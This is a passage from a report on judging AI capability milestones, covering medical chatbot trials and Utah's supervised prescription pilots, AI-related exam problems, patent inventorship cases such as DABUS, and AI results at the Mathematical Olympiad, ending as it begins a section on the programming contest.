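People who ask a chatbot about a headache do not describe it as neatly as an exam question would. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how much this matters. They recruited 1,298 people in Britain and gave them medical scenarios written by doctors. Each participant had to say which conditions might explain the symptoms and what to do next, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source.

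| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

People using a model did no better than the control group on either measure, and did worse at naming conditions, where the control group scored 47 per cent.

Participants often left out important details, and the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations. Even when they did, many participants failed to pick it from the suggestions or to put it in their answer. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar words, a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

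A medical exam doesn't test whether a candidate can pick out the relevant facts or advise a patient who must act on the answer, because the examiner has already selected the facts and the answer goes to a marker. Doctors usually practise both skills during their training. Bean and colleagues also found that neither exam-style questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how badly the models would do with real people.

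The participants were acting out scenarios, and a person who is actually ill might describe the symptoms more fully or take the advice more seriously. The three models were also from 2024, and newer ones are better at asking follow-up questions, so the gap may well have shrunk. The trial is still a strong reason not to infer from an exam score how well a model will perform with people, because the models performed so well on the written scenarios.

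Some evidence suggests that the gap is smaller when developers design a system to take a patient's history, or when trained staff use the model. Doctronic, an American company, reports comparing its medical chatbot with doctors in 500 urgent-care consultations. The chatbot's first-choice diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81 per cent of cases and its treatment plan in 99.2 per cent, according to the proposal attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The consultations involved real patients, an advantage over the Oxford trial. But the company tested its own product, and agreement with a doctor does not show that either was right. It would also help to know whether the doctors had seen the chatbot's conclusions before reaching their own.

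*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Kenya. Clinicians with access to an AI assistant made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI worked on the study with the company that runs the clinics. The result is compatible with the Oxford one, because clinicians know which details to type in and can recognise a bad suggestion. Forecasters setting a milestone for medical advice should therefore say who will use the system.

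### Cheating and the return to test centres

AI has also made the human results harder to interpret. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), an accountancy body based in Britain with more than 500,000 students, according to The Accountant, introduced exams at home during the Covid-19 pandemic. Since March 2026 it has held all its session-based exams in test centres, except in countries that have no centre, according to its *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*. In countries with a centre, it stopped selling remote places for its on-demand exams in November 2025.

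The ACCA's page attributes the change to concerns about security "as technology evolves" and does not mention AI. However, Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026) reports that the ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, explained that cheating methods had outpaced the safeguards and that AI tools had pushed the problem to a "tipping point".

Cheating weakens the evidence that a pass gives about a person. In the first section's invented example, 90 per cent of candidates with sound judgement passed and 15 per cent of those without it did, which gave a likelihood ratio of 6. Now suppose that 30 per cent of the candidates without it cheat, and that 90 per cent of the cheats pass. The pass rate among candidates without good judgement rises to

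$$0.7\times0.15+0.3\times0.9=0.375,$$

and the likelihood ratio falls to $0.9/0.375$, or 2.4. Anyone comparing an AI system with human candidates should therefore prefer results from supervised test centres. Otherwise the human scores may include answers that an AI wrote.

### California's AI-drafted questions

AI was only one of many reasons that California's February 2025 bar exam went wrong. To save money, the State Bar, which licenses the state's lawyers, decided to let candidates take the exam at home. Its usual supplier of multiple-choice questions did not allow that, so the State Bar hired the test-preparation company Kaplan to write new ones. The contract left out some of the required topics. The State Bar discovered the gap four months before the exam and asked ACS Ventures, the firm it paid to analyse the exam's statistics, to fill it. ACS Ventures drafted the missing questions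 with AI. The staff who knew about this did not tell the State Bar's leaders, and nobody now at the organisation can say who made the decision.

The California State Auditor compared results by source. Statistical analysis flagged a question if, for example, strong candidates were no more likely than weak ones to answer it correctly.

| Source | Questions | Flagged | Removed from scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
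| ACS Ventures, with AI | 29 | 13 (45%) | 21% |
| Kaplan | 117 | 19 (16%) | 15% |
| State Bar's exam for first-year law students | 54 | 8 (15%) | 11% |

If the AI-drafted questions had been as good as the others, about five of the 29 would have had problems instead of 13. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, but the table does not isolate the effect of AI. ACS Ventures had to fill gaps in a hurry, and its contract did not cover writing questions. The State Bar also had one legal expert checking all seven subjects, whereas its former supplier uses two per subject. The auditor concluded that using AI was "not inherently problematic".

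The reviews before the exam should have caught more of the faults. ACS Ventures ran panels of law teachers and recently licensed lawyers, who read every question without knowing its source. After the exam, the same firm judged how well its own questions had worked and helped choose which to score. The auditor recommended separating these roles. The State Bar of California (2026) accepted all the recommendations but disputed some of the findings.

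The California bar exam also shows why a milestone should not rely on the word "pass". Computers froze and crashed for many candidates, so the State Bar adjusted the scoring, and the pass rate rose from about 36 per cent to about 65 per cent. Axios' *California bar exam's AI scandal sets stage for high-stakes retake* (2025) reports that the state's Supreme Court lowered the passing score and ordered a return to the in-person format. An AI system that only just met the lower score would have passed without reaching the exam's normal standard. The criteria should name a score on a stated version of the exam. Stating the version also matters for long forecasts, because the State Bar has recommended that California adopt a new national exam in July 2028.

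### Utah's supervised trials

Utah is testing AI in medicine in a way that resembles supervised practice more than an exam. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular rules for a company for a limited time while it collects data. State and federal laws do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the federal drug regulator signalled that it would not intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026). In January 2026 the state began a 12-month trial with Doctronic, whose system renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written.

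A patient proves their identity and photographs the label or pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against a national database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. It can renew any of 192 listed medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days, but can't change a dose, start a new drug or supply controlled substances. It must pass complicated cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can ask for one at any time. The agreement loosens supervision in three phases:

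1. Doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it.
2. Doctors check every renewal for the next 1,000 patients afterwards.
3. Doctors check a sample of 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the trial to be suspended. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the trial was still in its first phase, with a doctor approving every renewal, and that it would move on only after the system had proved consistently safe. In an update at about that time, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic itself had used a published risk scale to rate the cases in which doctors disagreed with its system, and it rated none above "minor-to-moderate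 risk". The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit to patients.

This is much better evidence about prescribing than an exam score, because the system deals with real patients and someone counts its mistakes, but the numbers are small. Suppose doctors find no serious error in $n$ renewals. The highest error rate $p$ that is still plausible, by the usual 95 per cent standard, solves $(1-p)^n=0.05$. For 250 renewals, $p$ is about 1.2 per cent. For all 1,250 patients in the first two phases, counting one renewal each, it is about 0.24 per cent, or roughly one serious error in every 400 renewals.

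Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that checking becomes occasional instead of continuous as the phases advance. This is true of the third phase, which samples only 5 to 10 per cent of cases. Sampling is a good way to estimate how often common errors occur, but it is poor at finding rare ones. If the system makes one serious error in a month, the sample has only a 5 to 10 per cent chance of including it. Pharmacists, patients and the company's automatic monitoring might catch the error, but they are weaker checks than a doctor who reads every case.

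The measure of success also depends on the doctors, who may approve recommendations too readily when they see the system's answer and have hundreds to check. That would make agreement look higher than it should. Doctronic also collects the data and reports it to the state. An independent doctor who made each decision without seeing the system's answer would give a fairer comparison. In October 2026 the state announced that it was bringing in third-party evaluators, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements*.

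The programme has since added trials with three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Nolla's system can write new prescriptions for acne from a short list of skin treatments, according to another Becker's Hospital Review article from October, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Doctors approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, review those for the next 400 afterwards and then check a weekly sample. Starting a treatment takes more judgement than renewing one, yet doctors stop checking every prescription sooner than they do for Doctronic. The state may have decided that a mistake with an acne cream does less harm than one with a blood thinner, which is on Doctronic's list.

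A forecaster could use the move to the third phase as a milestone, since the state has to approve it. But the approval would also reflect how much risk Utah's officials will accept, and the state describes these agreements as temporary relief from rules, not as an endorsement of the technology. A more informative milestone would set a maximum rate of serious errors and a minimum number of cases, and would have independent doctors judge the cases. The evaluators would count every case, including those the system passed to a doctor, because a system that handed over all the difficult patients could have an excellent record on the rest.

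## Patent offices: what a grant shows

Patent offices should suit AI better than licensing boards do, because they judge a product. But examiners decide much less than the word "patented" suggests, and the best-known application for an AI's invention failed in most countries without a ruling on the invention itself.

### What an examiner decides

Every application contains claims, numbered sentences that set out what the owner could stop others from making, using or selling. The examiner tests each claim separately.

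A claim lacks novelty if one earlier document or product already has everything in it. It lacks inventive step, which Americans call non-obviousness, if someone with ordinary skill in the field would have arrived at it from what was already public. Examiners can combine several documents to judge inventive step, but hindsight can mislead them, because many good ideas look obvious once someone has explained them. A machine or circuit easily meets the usefulness test, but it is harder to meet for a chemical whose maker doesn't yet know what it does.

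Patent applications for inventions that use AI can also fail because the description doesn't let a skilled reader make the invention. Kampmann and Maidl (2026), in *Shedding light on the black box*, review six appeal decisions from the European Patent Office (EPO) on what such applications must disclose, and say some applicants fell far short of even the minimum.

Examiners do not assess whether an invention will sell or whether it matters to its field, so a slightly better clip for holding paper cups together can be patented. A newly discovered law of nature cannot be, however important it is. Examiners also rarely look into who had the idea, and counts of "AI patents" don't show this either. Esfandiari (2026), in *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time*, reports the latest annual figures from the data company IFI CLAIMS, but these cover patents on AI technology, whoever or whatever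 invented it.

### Allowance rates and second chances

Crouch (2026) reports in *The Real-Time View* that about 75 per cent of the American patent applications that reached an outcome in a given month in early 2026 became patents. By the reasoning used earlier for conferences, a single grant at that rate can multiply the odds that a system is better than the average applicant by at most $1/0.75$, or 1.33.

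Applicants abandoned the other 25 per cent. An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) can issue a "final" rejection, but the applicant can pay for another round, argue again and amend the claims. Suppose an inventor claims any cup whose wall locks on to the cup beside it, and the examiner finds an old patent for such a cup. The inventor can limit the claim to walls with a particular pattern of ridges. The examiner may well allow that claim, but it is worth less because rivals can use a different pattern. A forecaster who learns only that an AI's invention received a patent doesn't know how much the applicant had to narrow the claims to get it.

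The standard for granting a patent also changes over time. Crouch (2026) found that 59 per cent of applications filed in May 2006 became patents, compared with 82 per cent of those filed in early 2020, excluding the few still pending. Inventions are unlikely to have improved that much in fourteen years. A system that produced inventions of constant quality would have looked considerably more capable in 2020 than in 2006.

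The chance of a grant also depends on the applicant. Patently-O's *Large Entities Achieve Double the Patent Allowance Rate of Micro Entities* (2026) compares big companies with the smallest applicants, including many lone inventors. Big companies can pay for better lawyers and more rounds of argument, so an AI laboratory's success rate would partly measure its legal budget. The examiner also affects the outcome, and the USPTO has started a quality drive aimed at the areas of examination where its statistics deviate most from the norm.

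Examiners have little time. The USPTO received about 475,000 new applications in fiscal year 2025 and ended the year with 788,229 unexamined, according to its director, Squires (2026). According to *What the Fiscal Year 2026 (FY26) Examiner Performance Appraisal Plan (PAP) Means* (Datta and Shinbashi, 2026), the office employs nearly 9,000 examiners and raised their production standard from 95 to 100 per cent of the target in October 2025. Each examiner therefore has about 53 new applications a year, or one a week. Nobody can search everything ever published in that time, so some patents inevitably cover old ideas.

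A rival can ask the USPTO to reconsider a granted patent through inter partes review, but the office now accepts a smaller share of these requests. IPWatchdog's *USPTO Stats Show IPR Institution Rate Has Plummeted by 43%* (2026) puts the rate at around 65 per cent in October 2024 and around 37 per cent in February 2026. Patents cannot have improved fast enough to explain the fall, so a patent that has survived since 2025 has probably faced less scrutiny than one that survived the years before.

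### Koza's reinvented patents

John Koza's criteria for human-competitive results, described in the first section, put patents first. His list, *36 Human-Competitive Results Produced by Genetic Programming*, includes 23 that involve patents. In 21 of them, genetic programming arrived at something a person had already patented. Eleven of the 21 would infringe the earlier patent, because they contain everything in one of its claims. The other ten do the same job with a different design. The remaining two results were new inventions that Koza considered patentable.

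Koza reasoned that a patent office had once judged each of the earlier inventions new and non-obvious, so the machine's version would also have passed if it had come first. This test relies on the office's earlier judgment, so it requires no new application. Luck and legal budgets also matter much less, because the machine either produces the circuit or doesn't.

The weakness is that somebody had already shown that the problem could be solved and was worth solving. For example, genetic programming also rediscovered negative feedback, which Harold Black of the telephone company AT&T invented in 1927. His idea of feeding an amplifier's output back to reduce its own gain went so strongly against accepted practice that the American patent took nine years. Koza's team began with a statement of what Black had been trying to achieve and a way to score each candidate circuit. A better score meant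 the program was getting closer. Black had no such signal that his approach would work, and much of his achievement was in pursuing it anyway.

Six of the 21 results are better evidence than the rest because they match patents issued after January 1, 2000, including one for a variable capacitor circuit and another for a cubic function generator. Examiners had compared those patented inventions with roughly the same state of the art that Koza's team worked in. Matching a filter from 1917 is weaker evidence, since engineers had learned from eighty years of electronics which components to give the program and how to simulate them.

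Designs that perform a patented invention's function in a new way are more impressive than exact matches, because they might earn patents themselves and a language model can't have recalled them from its training data. The share of such designs grew, and in 2010 Koza reported that most of the results duplicating a patent's function were novel solutions.

The two new inventions concerned controllers, the devices that hold a machine at a set speed or temperature. One was a set of rules for tuning a standard controller, and the other was a group of three controllers of unusual design. Both outperformed the tuning rules that industry had used for decades. Koza and two colleagues, Martin Keane and Matthew Streeter, applied for a patent in July 2002 and received it in January 2005. A forecaster who had asked in 2000 when a patent office would grant a patent on something a program designed could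 have resolved the question when the patent was granted. Nobody had to decide whether the program was an inventor, because Koza and his colleagues had named themselves as the inventors.

### DABUS

In 2018 Stephen Thaler, the founder of Imagination Engines, applied for British patents on two inventions and then named an AI system called DABUS (Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience) as the inventor. One invention is a drinks container with a fractal wall, whose pits and bulges let containers lock together and make them easier to grip. The other is a light that flashes in a pattern meant to attract attention. Thaler says that DABUS had only general training, was not working on any particular problem, and recognised by itself that its ideas were new.

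The Artificial Inventor Project, which runs Thaler's campaign, took the application to 18 jurisdictions. These are the main results.

| Where and when | Result | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 2021 | Patent, with DABUS as inventor | No examination of novelty or inventive step |
| Australia, 2021–2022 | Win before one judge, then loss on appeal | Whether a machine can be an inventor |
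| United States, 2022 | Refusal | An inventor must be a human being |
| Britain, 2023 | Refusal | An inventor must be a human being |
| Germany, 2024 | Court accepts Thaler as inventor; examination continues | Almost any human contribution is enough |
| Switzerland, 2025 | Court accepts Thaler as inventor | Thaler had enough influence on DABUS |
| EPO, February 2026 | Refusal | Thaler's statements about the inventor conflict |
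| Japan, March 2026 | Refusal becomes final | An inventor must be a human being |

None of these results depended on whether the container was a good invention. South Africa checks only that an application is formally in order. The project's supporters point out that the inventor's name is one of the formalities, so the office did accept a machine as the inventor. *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim*, by the intellectual property firm Kangxin, counters that South Africa does not examine inventorship in international applications like this one, and calls the significance of the grant "certainly overblown". Kangxin has the stronger argument, because an office that doesn't look into a claim can't confirm it.

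The refusals are just as uninformative about ability. The US appeal court relied on the plain text of the Patent Act (Foley & Lardner, 2022). British judges unanimously reached the same conclusion about their own law, and said their ruling did not concern whether advances made by an autonomous machine are patentable (Insurance Journal, 2023).

The most useful evidence about the inventions comes from the British office. According to the project, both passed a preliminary examination there before Thaler named DABUS as the inventor. If so, the examiner had no reason to suspect a machine, which makes this close to the blind review required by the milestone described earlier. But the account comes from Thaler's side, and a preliminary examination does not grant a patent. EPO examiners raised further objections to the container application but never ruled on them.

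#### Why the EPO refused a second time

The EPO based its first refusal on the rule that a machine can't be an inventor. Its appeal board added that it knew of nothing to stop the user or owner of a device from naming themselves as the inventor, so Thaler filed again and named himself. But he attached a statement saying that DABUS had conceived the invention and that he was not an inventor "under traditional criteria".

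In the European Patent Office's *T 0528/25* (2026), a later board ruled that nobody could tell from this who the inventor was meant to be. It rejected a softer version, in which Thaler had "caused" DABUS to conceive the invention, for the same reason. In January 2026, weeks before the hearing, Thaler submitted a form naming only himself. The board accepted that this might solve the problem but refused to consider it, because the examiners had twice invited him to file a new request and he had declined. An applicant who had used the same machine to invent the same container, but had named himself as the inventor in 2018, would have gone on to the ordinary examination.

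The English High Court dismissed a similar attempt in September 2025 (Pinsent Masons, *High Court rejects new bid over Thaler’s AI invention patent*). Germany's highest civil court accepted nearly the same wording that the EPO had rejected, though on a slightly different form. It held that the kind and intensity of the human contribution are not decisive, and sent the application back for examination. The Swiss court found that Thaler had helped supply the data and train DABUS, had accepted its finished solutions, and had recognised that they amounted to an invention. That last finding contradicts Thaler's claim that DABUS itself recognised the invention. Forecasters who cite DABUS as an example of autonomous invention should give this contradiction some weight.

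Japan's Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's appeal on March 4, 2026, and SOFTIC, a Japanese software law centre, expects the legislature to settle whether AI-generated inventions deserve protection. At about the same time, the US Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's separate case over copyright in a machine-made work, ending that case (Holland & Knight, 2026). As of March 2026, he had appeals pending in five countries, including China and South Korea. In Canada, a Federal Court judge was expected to hear the case in the second half of 2026 (Bennett Jones, *Appeal Filed Thaler Challenges Refusal to Recognize AI*).

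### How American rules treat AI's share

Most applicants are trying to get a patent rather than make Thaler's point, and the rules give them good reason to say little about what an AI did.

The USPTO's first guidance on the subject, *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), acknowledged that an AI system may do things that would count as inventing if a person did them, but required a person to have contributed significantly to every claim. It assessed that contribution using the Pannu factors, a 1998 court test for joint inventorship. Designing a prompt to draw out a particular solution could qualify someone as an inventor. Only giving the AI a problem might not, and only owning the system would not.

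In November 2025 a new director withdrew the earlier guidance entirely. Under the USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), AI systems are tools, like laboratory equipment or a research database, and the Pannu factors apply only to joint inventorship among people. A person must have "conceived" the invention, meaning they had a specific and settled idea of the complete solution, not just a goal or a research plan. Patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) argue that the law has not changed, and that a new administration has told examiners to read the same court decisions in a way that favours granting patents.

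Suppose an engineer asks a model for a valve that won't stick, and the model replies with a complete and original design. Under the 2024 guidance, the engineer probably had not contributed enough to be an inventor. The 2025 guidance supports arguments on both sides. Before the model answered, the engineer had only a goal, which is not conception. But the USPTO also quotes old court decisions that let inventors use other people's ideas and learn from books or conversation, and after reading the answer the engineer certainly has a settled idea of the valve. If a colleague had supplied the design, the colleague would be the inventor. When a model supplies it, there is no one else to name, and the guidance does not analyze such a case.

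The uncertainty rarely comes up, because the USPTO presumes that the people named on an application are the inventors. It also did so under the 2024 rules, when it told applicants they would "rarely need to submit information regarding inventorship". The EPO does not verify the inventor's name. Applicants therefore risk losing the patent if they report that an AI had the idea, but will normally hear nothing if they leave the AI out. As long as this lasts, patent records will understate AI's share, so forecasters can't use them to track how that share changes.

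However, false statements about inventorship can be a crime in the United States, and a competitor fighting a patent in court can demand the inventors' notes and chat logs to try to show that no person conceived the invention. Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, argues that buyers should treat doubt over who contributed what as a separate risk and pay less for AI-assisted inventions accordingly. If buyers do, companies will have a reason to keep better records. Those records would be more informative than the patents, though most would stay private unless a case went to court.

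### AI in drafting, searching and prior art

Applicants already use AI to write applications. Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents* reports that in October 2026, current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta told a conference that experienced attorneys in blind tests often prefer AI-drafted patents to human-written ones. Google and Meta both sell AI, and an attorney's preference doesn't show that an examiner would approve the patent or that it would win in court. Still, it's plausible that well-written applications are approved more easily. If cheap drafting helps, the gap in allowance rates between large companies and the smallest applicants should narrow, which outsiders can check.

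Machine-generated text also makes it less clear what counts as public knowledge. Someone could publish millions of machine-written descriptions of possible products to stop others from patenting them. Most would fail as prior art, because a document can block a patent only if it tells a skilled reader how to make the product. As models improve, more of these descriptions are likely to meet that standard. In April 2024 the USPTO asked the public whether disclosures that no person had written or read should count as prior art, and whether access to AI should raise the level of skill that examiners attribute to an ordinary practitioner.

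The second of those questions matters more for forecasting. Shah (2026), in *AI and your invention*, warns inventors that AI tools often learn from overlapping sources and may give similar answers to similar prompts. If any competent engineer could get the same valve by asking a popular chatbot, it is hard to call the valve non-obvious, even if no earlier document describes it. Such a valve could still get a patent, because examiners work mostly from documents and do not put the problem to a chatbot. A forecaster can do so by giving the problem to several general models trained before the filing date and counting how many propose the claimed solution. If most do, the grant shows little about the system that received the credit.

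Examiners also use AI, mainly to search for prior art. In October 2025 the USPTO began a pilot in which an AI tool searches before the examiner starts and sends the applicant a list of up to ten relevant documents. Better searching should catch more old ideas, which would make later grants stronger evidence than earlier ones. It would also change the pass rate again, so any comparison of AI and human applications should use ones from the same year.

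### Terms for a patent milestone

A milestone based on a patent should exclude offices that don't examine novelty and inventive step, which rules out the South African grant. It should also require a full patent, because in 2022 Germany granted Thaler a utility model, a lesser right that the office registers without examining either point. The milestone should base its deadline on the filing date, since applications commonly take two to four years to resolve. The examiner's first written opinion on novelty and inventive step usually arrives much sooner and is a good early signal.

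Requiring grants from two patent offices for the same invention would reduce the effect of one lenient examiner, although examiners at different offices read each other's search results, so their errors are not independent. The developer should register every invention it files, along with the system's original output, so that the arbiters can count the abandoned applications and see which features people added while amending the claims. Examiners don't consider an invention's importance, so engineers in the field should say separately whether they would use it.

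A USPTO grant is a poor milestone for AI autonomy. An invention conceived by an AI alone can't lawfully get an American patent, so an applicant could get one only by overstating a person's contribution. A German grant is a better choice because an applicant there can honestly name the person who set the system to work.

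## Competitions: what a win shows

Competitions control more of the conditions than patent offices do. Every contestant gets the same problems, time limit and marking scheme, and the organisers publish the scores, so anyone can see where a machine's result would fall among the human ones. The problems are also new, so a system finished before the contest can't have memorised the answers. It may have seen similar problems, but so have human contestants after years of practice.

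A time limit constrains a machine much less than it constrains a person. In July 2025 Terence Tao, a former Olympiad gold medallist, explained why by imagining a human team whose leader changed the rules. The leader might put the students in a device that gave them months of thinking time during a four-and-a-half-hour exam, let all six work on a problem together, or hand in only their best answer. Tao thought that students who could not always reach bronze under the normal rules might then win gold reliably. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), which quotes Tao, objects that nearly all high-school students would still score zero with most of this help. That objection is fair if the question is whether a system can do something few people can, but Tao's point matters more for comparing a system with the medallists or with another company's system.

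A contest also leaves out much of what researchers do. Olympiad organisers choose problems that they already know the answers to and expect gifted school pupils to solve in about 90 minutes each. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, recalled that he arrived at university with an Olympiad gold medal and was in no position to help the researchers there. Daniel Litt, the mathematician who bet against AI-written *Annals* papers, noted that good research takes months or years. In a comment reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), he added that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. The proof by Claude and Levent Alpöge, described earlier, came sixteen months later. Litt was right that an Olympiad score did not show research ability, but AI systems gained that ability soon afterwards.

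### The Olympiad from 2024 to 2026

Google DeepMind's systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Experts first translated the problems into formal languages such as Lean, and the computation took two to three days. Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, both former gold medallists, marked the solutions by the criteria used for students. According to Scientific American, the systems scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

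A year later, Google's Gemini Deep Think read the problems in ordinary language and wrote its proofs within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours a day. The IMO's coordinators, who mark the students' work, gave it 35 points for solving five problems, exactly the gold threshold. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) explains that the system explored many possible solutions in parallel, and that Google had trained it on additional proofs and given it a collection of good solutions and some general hints about Olympiad problems.

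OpenAI's experimental model solved the same five problems under the same time limit, without tools or internet access. The company did not take part officially, so it recruited three former medallists, who marked each proof independently and then had to agree on the score. OpenAI published the proofs, and *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes those its writer read from both companies as complete, though the OpenAI model's language was strange. The score is believable even though OpenAI chose the markers.

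Official marking settles whether the proofs are right but not how the company obtained them. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation could not validate the methods, the amount of computing used, whether humans helped or whether the results could be reproduced. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by someone who attended, disputes the phrase "officially graded" and calls for controlled tests run by an outside arbiter. To check how the answers were produced, the arbiter would also need access to the computers.

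The regulations of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) admit only teams of up to six contestants from invited countries, so an AI system cannot win a medal. A milestone should therefore require a score at or above the gold threshold rather than "a gold medal".

The organisers set the gold threshold from the students' scores, so it changes from year to year. It was 29 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025. *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025), published just before the contest by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calls medals a fickle measure for this reason. Results also depend on the particular problems. In 2025 more than 15 per cent of contestants solved problem 3, the best result for a third problem in a decade, but only 6 of the 630 contestants fully solved problem 6, according to Willison. With five fairly approachable problems and one very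 hard one, the exam couldn't distinguish a system that had just reached gold level from one that was considerably better. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that in May Deep Think had already solved a medium-hard problem from the American olympiad.

The set-up matters here, as it did in the licensing exams. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already on sale, scored only about 31 per cent on the 2025 problems in an outside test. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had the same model check and repair its own proofs, and it reached gold level. The method also worked with Grok-4 and GPT-5. A low score may therefore reflect a poor set-up, so a forecaster should hesitate to conclude from one failed attempt that a model lacks the ability.

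In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their AI systems had achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), as did only seven of the 666 human contestants. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu says that the rules prohibited human intervention and that the IMO's organisers marked the solutions.

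An investor, Deedy Das, then gave the problems to four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that each scored 42 points. His private test is weaker evidence than official marking. But if his results are roughly right, the Olympiad can no longer rank the leading systems, two years after the best system took days to reach silver.

### The bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano

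In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance. They looked for an event on which their forecasts differed and settled on an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance of this happening in the contests from 2022 to 2025 at 8 per cent, while Yudkowsky put it at 16 per cent or more. Christiano gave a 4 per cent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, usually problem 6.

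The 2025 results settled the main question in Yudkowsky's favour. According to a comment under Christiano's post, the Manifold market on the bet resolved Yes with his confirmation. Neither company's system solved problem 6, so Christiano's doubts about the hardest problem held up for the period of the bet.

They kept score in bits, a measure of how much better one forecast did than the other. Taking Yudkowsky's figure as 16 per cent, he would gain

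$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08}=1 \text{ bit}$$

if an AI reached gold, and Christiano would gain

$$\log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84}\approx 0.13 \text{ bits}$$

if none did. One bit means that Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability. It is a small amount of evidence about whose wider view of AI is better, and Christiano thought it reasonable not to update much, since neither of them had studied the question for long.

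Other forecasters were also surprised. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces median forecasts of when an AI would win gold, which moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later and 2026 in July 2024. On July 12, 2025, three days before the exam, the market on the bet still put the chance at only 45 per cent. Christiano later said he had first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach, but raised his estimate within a week after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. He blamed a tendency to overestimate the difficulty of tasks in one's own field.

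Christiano had also written beforehand that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, with a smaller change if the hardest problems remained unsolved. That would double the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, so he was treating a gold as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2. Forecasters rarely say in advance how much a result would change their estimates, but doing so makes it harder to exaggerate or dismiss the result afterwards.

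The bet needed many more conditions than "gold". Christiano's later clarification, posted on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, covers these points:

- *Date.* Before the exam, the developer must have written the software, have the computers in place and have chosen the settings. An attempt within a week of the exam gets the benefit of the doubt.
- *Time.* The system has four and a half hours for each day's problems. If the developer reports times only for the problems it solved, Christiano assumes that the system divided its time equally among the rest.
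- *Attempts.* The system may generate many proofs and choose one by an automatic rule. The developer may not make a hundred full attempts and announce the best.
- *Marking.* There is no partial credit. The company may mark its own work if the verdict is defensible, but doubts about a proof too long for any human to have written count against it.
- *Translation.* People may put a problem into formal language, provided this would give a human contestant no meaningful help.

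AlphaProof's 2024 result would have exceeded the time limit even with one more point. The 2025 results met the conditions, going by the companies' accounts. However, the conditions don't limit total cost, and one commentator was 80 per cent confident that a 2025 run had cost more than $1 million in computing. Such a cost would matter a great deal if the question is what AI can do cheaply, but not if it is what AI can do at all.

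Even with this list, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about dates. Yudkowsky had spoken of the "technical capability existing by end of 2025", whereas Christiano meant a system built before the contest. A model completed in October that solved July's problems would have satisfied only Yudkowsky's wording. The original IMO Grand Challenge, which inspired the bet, also required developers to release the system publicly before the first day. Yudkowsky objected to that rule in 2021 because it could produce a No even if the ability existed. The rule would have produced a No in 2025, when OpenAI's model was an unreleased experiment and Google was still preparing to give its own to testers.

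### The programming final

At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students share one computer and have five hours to write programs that solve a set of problems. Judges run each program on hidden test cases, and a problem counts as solved only if the program passes them all. Teams may resubmit, but each rejected attempt adds a time penalty if they eventually solve the problem.

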